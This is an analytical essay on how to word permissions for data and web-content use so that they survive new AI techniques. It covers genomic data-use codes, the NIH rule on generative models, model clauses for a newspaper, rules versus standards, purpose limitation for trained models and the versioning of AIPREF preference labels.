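| NPU | Use by not-for-profit organisations only |
| IRB | The researcher needs ethics approval |
| NMDS | No general development of methods, such as software or algorithms |

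Data from a diabetes study might carry the codes DS (disease-specific research), with diabetes named as the disease, and NPU (not-for-profit use only). These codes would allow a university to use the data for diabetes research, but not a drug company.

Software can do much of this matching. In *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight*, Cabili and colleagues (2021) were able to translate the consent terms of 118 of 123 datasets into the codes, as well as all 52 research proposals they examined. In every case they compared, the software reached the same decision as the human data access committee. The test came from a single institution, and committees remain useful for datasets like the five that did not fit, because they can read the original consent form, ask the applicant a question or refuse the request.

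The list can also change without altering permissions already given. Each code has a permanent identifier, and the maintainers publish dated versions. They retire a code by marking it obsolete, so an archive can still find out what an old label meant. One early code combined not-for-profit organisations with non-commercial use. The maintainers later added a separate code for each, because a university can run a commercial project and a company can do non-commercial research.

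Most of the codes describe aims, people and conditions, so a committee can apply them to AI without adding a new code. Training a model to find genetic causes of heart disease is biomedical research whether the researchers use a neural network or a spreadsheet. NMDS is the exception, because a committee would have to decide whether building a general model of the human genome, which others would adapt to many diseases, counts as developing a method.

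### The NIH notice on trained models

Purpose codes do not control what happens to a model after the approved project. Suppose a team gets data labelled HMB, trains a generative model for medical research and posts its parameters online. Anyone could then adapt the model to study ancestry, a use the HMB label excludes.

In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and stores much of this data, issued a notice on generative AI and controlled-access human genomic data, which researchers may use only after a committee approves their project. The agency warned that generative models can leak their training data, so it applied its existing rules for derivatives (data made from the original records) to these models. Approved researchers may train a generative model within their project, but they may not share the model or its parameters with people who lack approval for the data,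 or keep them after the project closes.

The agency asked who could end up holding something made from the data, and for how long, so it did not have to decide whether training is a new purpose. Both were among the properties that separated the technical routes for the newspaper's article. An adapter trained on the genomes would contain numbers learned from them, so it fits the agency's rule more easily than it fits AIPREF's definition of training.

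The notice has weaknesses too. Because it relies on the technical label "generative," it might not cover a model that only predicts a patient's risk of disease, even though such a model could still reveal something about the people in its training data. The restriction also hinders science, because other laboratories cannot check or build on a model unless they get approval for the underlying data themselves. A careful developer who could show that a model leaks nothing might reasonably want an exception.

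### What the lasting permissions had in common

For the permissions that remained usable, someone other than the user of the work or data decided what they allowed. Judges did this for the film and book contracts, and committees do it for genomic data. The judges and committees could also impose consequences, such as damages or a refusal of access. Under P3P and Do Not Track, each website interpreted its own duties and usually lost nothing by choosing the reading that suited it.

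Wording also helped permissions last, but less clearly. "Motion picture" and "biomedical research" still applied as techniques changed because neither depends on a particular machine. But P3P failed even though it also named aims. Stein found a fairly clear answer in the narrow phrase "in book form", and its narrowness benefited the authors. A permission therefore doesn't have to be broad to last, and authors can lose out when a broad one does.

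Evidence from three areas cannot support a much stronger conclusion than that. The copyright cases cover only disputes that people thought worth a lawsuit, and leave out those that were settled informally. Two of the three main rulings were also not the final decision on their facts. The Data Use Ontology has always operated with committees, so nobody knows how well its codes would work alone. It also serves researchers who give their names, depend on funders and expect to ask for data again.

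The clinic's position is more like that of the genomic archives, because it knows its supplier and can cut off access to the messages. The regional newspaper is in a harder position because it publishes to strangers, and most of the companies that read its preferences also decide what those preferences mean.

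## In what terms can permitted uses be written so that they last?

The regional newspaper can't choose which companies read its preferences, but its editors can choose the wording. Suppose they have decided that search engines may link to the paper's articles, and that a reader may do what she likes with an article she has opened, including having an assistant summarise or remember it. They have also decided that no company may use the paper's reporting to answer other people's questions without a licence. A lawyer could write this policy in at least six ways, and each would treat a new technique differently.

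### Six clauses for one policy

| What the clause names | Model clause |
|---|---|
| Technique | "You may not use our articles to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model." |
| What users see | "You may show users links to our articles, with the headline and up to 25 words of text. You may not show them anything else made from our articles." |
| What remains | "You may process our articles by any method. Apart from an index that only produces links, whatever you keep from them must serve only the person who asked, let nobody else recover the text, be removable on its own, and be gone within a year." |
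| Effect | "You may not offer anything, made directly or indirectly from our articles, that people are likely to use in place of reading them." |
| Compatibility | "You may use our articles only in ways compatible with our reasons for publishing them, which are to inform readers and to pay for reporting. Relevant factors include what readers expect, the consequences for us and any safeguards." |
| Closed list | "You may index our articles, show links to them with up to 25 words of text, and open or summarise a page for a reader who has asked for it. Every other use needs our written permission." |

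The technique clause takes its definition of training from the September draft by Keller and Thomson. Companies already describe the technique differently, though the clause looks like the most exact of the six. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* refers to "foundational generative AI training", which, read narrowly, excludes fine-tuning a finished model. Google will apply the same robots.txt token to both training and grounding.

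The clause about what remains uses the four properties that distinguished the technical routes for the pool article: how long the effect lasts, whom it reaches, whether someone can recover the source, and whether the company can remove it. The IETF's *AIPREF Vocab* (2025), a proposal from January of that year, would have let publishers state preferences about data retention as well as use. Keller and Thomson's current vocabulary has no label for retention.

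The word "indirectly" would make a flat ban on training far too broad, but the effect clause can include it because that clause applies only where people stop reading the newspaper.

### Testing the clauses on six uses

Six uses put the clauses to work:

- An assistant answers strangers from an index that contains the pool article.
- A reader's assistant saves a note about the article so that it can remind her in May.
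- A company trains an adapter on the paper's archive for one customer, a hotel chain, whose staff use it to advise guests.
- A company trains a cache on the article and loads it whenever anybody asks about the pool.
- A developer trains its own model on another assistant's answers about the pool.
- A reader asks her agent to open the article and summarise it.

Each cell in the table shows, in order, whether the clause settles the matter before the use happens, whether the answer matches the editors' wish, and whether an outsider without access to the company's computers could check that the company complied. "Later" means that a judge or regulator would have to decide afterwards, and the next word gives the likely result. A lone "no" means careful readers could disagree about what the clause covers.

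| Use | Editors' wish | Technique | What users see | What remains | Effect | Compatibility | Closed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from retrieved pages | Refuse | yes, no, no | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes | later, yes, no | later, unsure, no | yes, yes, yes |
| Long-term memory | Allow | yes, yes, no | yes, no, no | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, no | later, yes, no | yes, no, no |
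| Adapter for one customer | Refuse | no | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, no | later, yes, no | later, yes, no | yes, yes, no |
| Trained cache | Refuse | no | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes | later, yes, no | later, unsure, no | yes, yes, yes |
| Distillation from answers | Refuse | no | no | no | later, yes, no | later, unsure, no | no |
| Page fetched by a user's agent | Allow | yes, yes, no | yes, no, no | yes, yes, yes | later, no, no | later, yes, no | yes, yes, no |

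The technique clause gives the right result for two uses, but only because it forbids so little. It lets the assistant answer strangers, which the editors most wanted to stop, and it leaves open whether it covers adapters and caches. Outsiders can also hardly check whether a provider complies. Even the planted-signal test that Google researchers tried on simulated providers missed at least a third of the violators.

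The clause about what users see treats retrieval and a trained cache alike, because both give strangers the date. It gives the wrong result when a reader's own assistant summarises the article, since a summary is more than 25 words from the text. An exception for pages that the user chose would fix this. Keller and Thomson's AI Use category has such an exception, but the working group has not yet decided whether it covers a pasted web address.

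The clause about what remains works best, partly because the editors can test it. They pick a real detail that only their paper has reported, such as the name of the roofing contractor, and ask an assistant about it from a new account. If the assistant gives the name and the newspaper's server log shows no visit at that moment, the company has probably kept something from the article. The editors can't tell whether it kept text, an adapter or a cache, but the clause covers all three. The result could mislead them if a rival site has copied the story. They also can't test the hotel chain's adapter, because only the hotel's staff can use it.

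This clause has a serious loophole, however, because a company could comply with it by fetching the article afresh for every question and keeping nothing, even while answering a thousand strangers a day. The editors would need to add the limit on what users see, in a separate sentence from the one on what a company stores. The requirement that nobody else can recover the text would also cause arguments, because researchers still don't know how much a determined person could extract from a trained cache.

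Four of the six clauses don't cover distillation, because they govern the newspaper's articles and the developer has only answers from another company's model. The effect clause covers it in principle, but the editors would have to show that the date in the new model came from their report and not from the council's website.

Several marks are open to argument, and they depend on what the editors want. The technique clause would suit a newspaper much better if it wanted to appear in AI answers but stay out of training. The clinic wants something different again, and its contract might read: "You may process a patient's messages by any method to arrange her own appointments. Whatever you keep from them must reach only that patient and the staff who arrange her appointments, and you must be able to delete it separately." The clause names the people who may receive the information, in line with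 contextual integrity. A clause that only limited which other users could receive the information would not have stopped the letter about the patient's psychotherapy, because her employer doesn't use the clinic's software.

### When a refusal blocks something good

A closed list gives clear answers because it forbids every use its author did not think of, including some valuable ones. Noble (2026), in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, published by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, defends automated access because it powers tools for finding, preserving and analysing information online. The newspaper's editors had no objection to an assistant remembering an article for the reader who opened it, but their closed list forbids this because they left it out.

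A use that has been refused can still be allowed later if someone is there to answer requests. Keller and Thomson's draft accepts that a specific agreement will usually override a general preference, so a web archive with a newspaper's written permission wouldn't have to wait for the editors to change their robots.txt file. This helps a well-known archive but does little for a student who wants to compare 4,000 local newspapers. Most of those newspapers will never reply, and under a closed list the student can't use them without permission.

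The objection is therefore strong for the open web and weak for a contract between two parties who talk to each other. On the web, the editors could narrow the refusal by adding the clause about what remains, so that an unlisted use is allowed if it keeps nothing that serves other people and shows users no more than a link and 25 words. The student could then count how often local papers mention swimming pools and publish the totals, if the wording treats statistics separately from text. A list of named exceptions would be simpler, and early AIPREF drafts mentioned some, such as accessible formats and research, but the editors would have to predict the good uses, just as they would have to predict the bad ones to write a list of bans.

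### When the harm shows late

The effect clause covers any technique, but people may argue for years about whether the effect occurred. In the dispute over AI Overviews, for example, a regional newspaper can't use either Ahrefs' click figures or Google's reply to work out how many visits it lost.

A controlled trial could show whether AI answers reduce visits to a newspaper's site. Suppose Google showed no AI answer for a random half of the searches in which the newspaper ranks first. With invented figures of 10,000 searches in each half, 400 lead to a visit without the AI answer and 240 with it. That 40% fall is far more than chance would explain. But if a small paper has only 500 searches in each half, the same rates produce 20 visits and 12, a gap that chance could easily cause. Small papers would have to pool their results. Only the company that runs the service can run the trial, so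 the rule has to require the company to do it.

Until there are trial results, the rule can use a presumption. The editors' clause could treat any answer that draws mainly on one article and exceeds 25 words as a replacement, unless the company shows by trial that visits did not fall. This gives the company a reason to run the trial and the editors a rule to apply in the meantime. Some harmless answers will count as replacements at first. The length limit will also miss some short answers that do replace the article, such as "The pool reopens on 12 May", which is six words long and contains everything most readers wanted.

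A rule that defines permitted uses by their effects works better when companies must also be able to remove whatever they keep. Otherwise, a regulator's finding may come too late to undo the use. By the time the regulator establishes that AI answers drawn from an article replaced visits to it, the company may have trained a model on the article, and removing it from the model's parameters is difficult.

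### What a precise rule costs and saves

Lawyers would call the effect and compatibility clauses *standards* and the other four *rules*. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an influential article in the economic analysis of law, defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. A court decides the content of a standard afterwards, for example by judging whether a driver's speed was reasonable. Rules generally cost more to write, but standards cost more to use because everyone who has to follow one must predict what a court will decide. A rule therefore makes most sense for conduct that happens often.

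A small model shows what this means for purpose categories. The figures are an illustration and estimate nothing real. Let n be the number of decisions a year in which somebody has to work out whether a use is allowed, T the number of years the rule stays useful, s the saving per decision compared with applying a standard, and D the extra cost of drafting the rule. The rule pays if

```
n × T × s > D
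```

Suppose an association of regional newspapers spends €200,000 more on a precise definition than a general clause would have cost. Its members and the companies that use their articles together face 500 decisions a year, and the definition saves €200 in legal advice on each. That saves €100,000 a year, which recovers the extra cost in two years.

| How the definition fares | Total saving | Drafting cost | Result |
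|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for five years | €500,000 | €200,000 | €300,000 gain |
| Useful for one year | €100,000 | €200,000 | €100,000 loss |
| Useful for five years, with four amendments at €40,000 each | €500,000 | €360,000 | €140,000 gain |

Faster technical change alone can turn the gain into a loss. If each year brings the same chance p that a new technique defeats the definition, the definition lasts 1/p years on average, and the condition becomes n × s / p > D. With the association's figures, the gain becomes a loss once p exceeds 0.5. The last row shows that a definition the association has to repair every year can still be worth having if repairs take much less work than starting again.

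The model is too favorable to rules in one respect. People often keep applying an out-of-date definition and get quick but wrong answers, which makes s negative, whereas the model assumes that the definition merely stops helping. For example, a company that relies on "modify the learned parameters" to justify a public adapter saves the price of a legal opinion, but its mistake harms the newspaper.

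p is hard to estimate for AI vocabularies. The AIPREF category called AI Output lasted from October to December 2025, and "foundation model" stayed in the definition of training until April 2026. These were non-binding drafts, and the group changed them largely because its members disagreed, so the dates give little evidence of how quickly new technology makes a finished rule outdated.

The size of n is easier to judge, and it differs greatly between the two organisations. Crawlers make an enormous number of decisions about the newspaper's pages, and a lawyer cannot assess each one for compatibility, so even a short-lived rule is worth writing there. The clinic may face three doubtful features a year from its supplier. If a legal opinion on each costs €1,500, detailed definitions that cost €20,000 to draft would take more than four years to pay for themselves. The clinic would probably do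 better with a general clause and a named person to ask.

An open test can be combined with detailed guidance because, as Kaplow (2012) points out in *General Characteristics of Rules*, how detailed a law is and when lawmakers supply the detail are separate choices. They can supply it beforehand or leave it to a later decision. When the European Data Protection Board explains with worked examples how legitimate interests apply to web scraping, it adds detail to an open test before most companies are in court. A publisher or clinic can do the same on a small scale by answering questions about its own clause and keeping a record of the answers.

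Standards carry a further risk when some of the parties are very large. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that watches what firms do before it sets the final requirement. The regulator learns from their behaviour what compliance costs them. But a firm that is large relative to the market will choose its behaviour to influence the requirement, which it can't do when the regulator fixes a rule in advance. The paper applies this to financial regulation, but the compatibility clause invites the same conduct because it depends on what readers expect, and readers come to expect what Google has been doing for the past two years. Large companies can also influence a rule during its drafting, though, as search companies did in the AIPREF group.

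A law that names a technique can still leave uncertainty. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon criticises the European Commission's proposed legal bases for AI training for creating new uncertainty, which companies with large legal departments can manage and small ones can't. "Developing and operating AI" is a technical description, but it is so broad that its limits would depend on later decisions, as the limits of a legal standard do.

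### A model that carries its purpose with it

All six clauses apply to people who handle the articles. A model made from those articles, or from patients' data, can pass to someone who never agreed to any clause. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), the philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier propose to close this gap by attaching a purpose to the model itself.

Their main example is a research group at a university hospital that trains a model to detect depression and anxiety from recordings of patients' voices. The patients volunteered in order to improve psychiatric care. If the recordings are anonymous and nobody can extract personal data from the finished model, the GDPR doesn't stop the hospital from selling the model to an insurer, because it doesn't cover anonymous data. The insurer could then run the model on recordings of people who phone its hotline. The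 GDPR applies at that stage, because the insurer is inferring something about a particular person, but applicants who refuse consent may not get a policy.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would add two rules. The first would let people train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected, so the hospital couldn't sell the model for insurance scoring. The second would stop the insurer from training its own model on the anonymous recordings. Anyone who trains on a dataset would have to prove what purpose it was collected for, and both the training and the use of the model would have to stay within that purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call this duty to trace the data's origin "backward accountability".

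The proposal differs from the GDPR in whom it protects. Purpose limitation in data protection law mainly gives people control over information about themselves. The voice model threatens people whose voices were never in the training set, since it can guess the diagnosis of anyone who speaks on the phone. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore regard possessing such a model as a form of power that needs public oversight, even before anyone uses it.

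To enforce this, the proposal would require every developer to assess beforehand what a model could be used for, including uses the developer does not intend. If the assessment finds possible high-risk uses, the developer would have to register the model in a public database. A developer who wants to publish the parameters of such a model would have to wait for a supervisory authority's decision. The authority could instead require hosted access, where outsiders can send requests to the model but can't download it.

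In principle, this holds up well against new techniques. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier treat the learned parameters as data in their own right, so an adapter trained on the patients' voices would presumably be limited to the same purpose as a full model. A company that used the hospital's model to label recordings and trained an insurance model on the labels would also be using the hospital's model for a forbidden purpose. The weak point is enforcement. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise the GDPR's compatibility test because organisations apply it to themselves, yet their own system also begins with a developer assessing its own model. A developer who overlooked insurance scoring, or preferred not to mention it, would never reach registration.

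### Models without a single purpose

The usual objection to purpose limitation is that it makes no sense for general-purpose models. In 2024 the ICO consulted on how to apply the principle at different stages in the life of generative AI. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, replied that the regulator should not apply it to general-purpose generative models, because their potential uses are unknown by definition.

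The objection holds against the first of Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rules if that rule is read literally. A large language model is trained on recipes, court reports, love letters and repair manuals, and no single purpose matches the reasons people had for writing them. A developer would have to state a purpose so wide that it excluded nothing, or stop building such models. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier write mainly about data collected for a specific reason, such as medical records, and the rule fits that data much better.

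But a developer who can't list every use can still exclude some. The uses that worry Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, such as insurance scoring and screening job applicants, are well known. A general model could come with a list of excluded uses instead of a stated purpose, as models under OpenRAIL licences already do, and a specialised version could be given a purpose when someone adapts it. If the clinic's supplier tunes a general model on patients' messages, "arranging appointments" describes the tuned version's purpose well, whatever the original was for.

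Since 2024, it has also become harder to protect people by restricting what a single model may be used for. A capable general model may be able to infer depression from the transcript of a phone call without having been trained on the hospital's recordings. Restricting the purpose of the hospital's model would honor the hospital's commitment to its patients, but it would protect insurance applicants only if the insurer had no other way to make the same guess. A direct ban on inferring diagnoses in insurance would probably protect applicants better.

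The AIPREF draft's provisional section on passing preferences on with a model is a weaker version of the same idea. A developer could either report the full range of preferences attached to the training data or state which uses are consistent with them. This works well for a search company's ranking model, because if publishers allowed search and refused training, the company can label the model "search only".

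A general model is a harder case, because its developer would have to combine preferences from millions of sites. The draft's rule that the strictest preference wins covers only conflicting statements about a single work. If the developer applied it to the whole model anyway, one site that wrote "train-ai=y, search=n" could keep the model out of search engines. If the developer reported only percentages, the next user would learn that, say, 3% of sites objected to something, but not what to do about it. The draft also lets every recipient ignore the preferences, whereas Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would bind whoever reuses the model.

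### Keeping the words up to date

Whatever the wording, somebody will have to add to it, and old software will still be reading the file when they do. Suppose that in 2028 the AIPREF group adds a label for adapters and a way to give a preference a review date. The newspaper writes:

```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n;review=2028, adapt-ai=n
```

Both "review" and "adapt-ai" are invented, but the format allows them. Software that follows the September 2026 draft must ignore labels and attached details that it doesn't recognise, so an old crawler would read "train-ai=n" and skip the rest, including the part about adapters. The line wouldn't cause errors, but the newspaper couldn't tell which companies had updated their software.

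The effect of a new label on old crawlers depends on where the label comes from. If the group creates "adapt-ai" by dividing the existing training category, an old crawler still refuses adapters under the broader label. If the group treats adapters as a separate use outside training, the old crawler has no preference to follow for them. New labels are therefore safer as subdivisions of old ones, which is an argument for the nested categories that the group dropped in August. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* instead reuses an ordinary robots.txt line, so a crawler that doesn't recognize the training token ignores it, as it would a rule for another crawler.

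Changing what an existing label means is riskier than adding a new one. An editor who wrote "train-ai=n" after reading the April draft was refusing the "refinement" of a generative model. Under the September draft, the same line means refusing a modification of the model's learned parameters, and it has no version number to show which meaning the editor intended. Changes are to be expected in a draft, but once the vocabulary is final, the group would do better to copy the genomic archives, which retire a code and issue a new one instead of redefining it.

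The draft's "unknown" value describes unlabelled uses more accurately than a two-value system, which would treat every omission as consent or refusal. But "unknown" leaves the decision to the company. A vocabulary could let publishers set the default with a label that meant "no to anything I haven't mentioned". That label would work like a closed list, and would be open to the same objection, that it rules out valuable uses nobody foresaw.

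Categories also need a rule for overlaps, and the draft requires anyone who defines a new category to state how to resolve any overlap with existing ones. A fixed order of priority, such as the one that puts search first, is quick to apply and easy to test in software. But it favours the same label every time, so the choice of which label takes priority deserves more argument than one sentence in a draft. If purchases by agents became a category, for example, publishers and shopping services would disagree about whether "search" should override it.

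A review date prompts someone to check the wording before it fails. IETF drafts already have such a date because they last at most six months (the September draft expires on 18 March 2027), but a finished standard has no expiry date. A clause with a review date should also state what happens if nobody reviews it, because a use becomes forbidden when its permission lapses and allowed when a ban on it lapses. For patients' messages, refusal is the safer result. For a shared web vocabulary, it is probably better for the old meaning to continue, since the operators of millions of sites would not notice the date.

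Someone also needs the power to make the change. Under the AIPREF draft, only a further IETF standard can extend the vocabulary. This protects publishers from sudden redefinition, but it relies on a group already more than a year late with its first version. The UK's competition regulator can move faster under its clause requiring Google's controls to evolve, but that clause covers only Google. An AI company can amend its own terms fastest, but the 2025 changes to consumer terms show the drawback of leaving that power with the company that the terms restrain.

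The clinic's contract can let the supplier propose a new use of messages at any time, with 60 days' notice, but require the clinic's written agreement before the feature is turned on for its patients. The supplier must state what it would keep, who could receive it and how the clinic could have it deleted. If nobody at the clinic answers the email, the feature stays off, whereas Microsoft treated its consumer users' silence as agreement.
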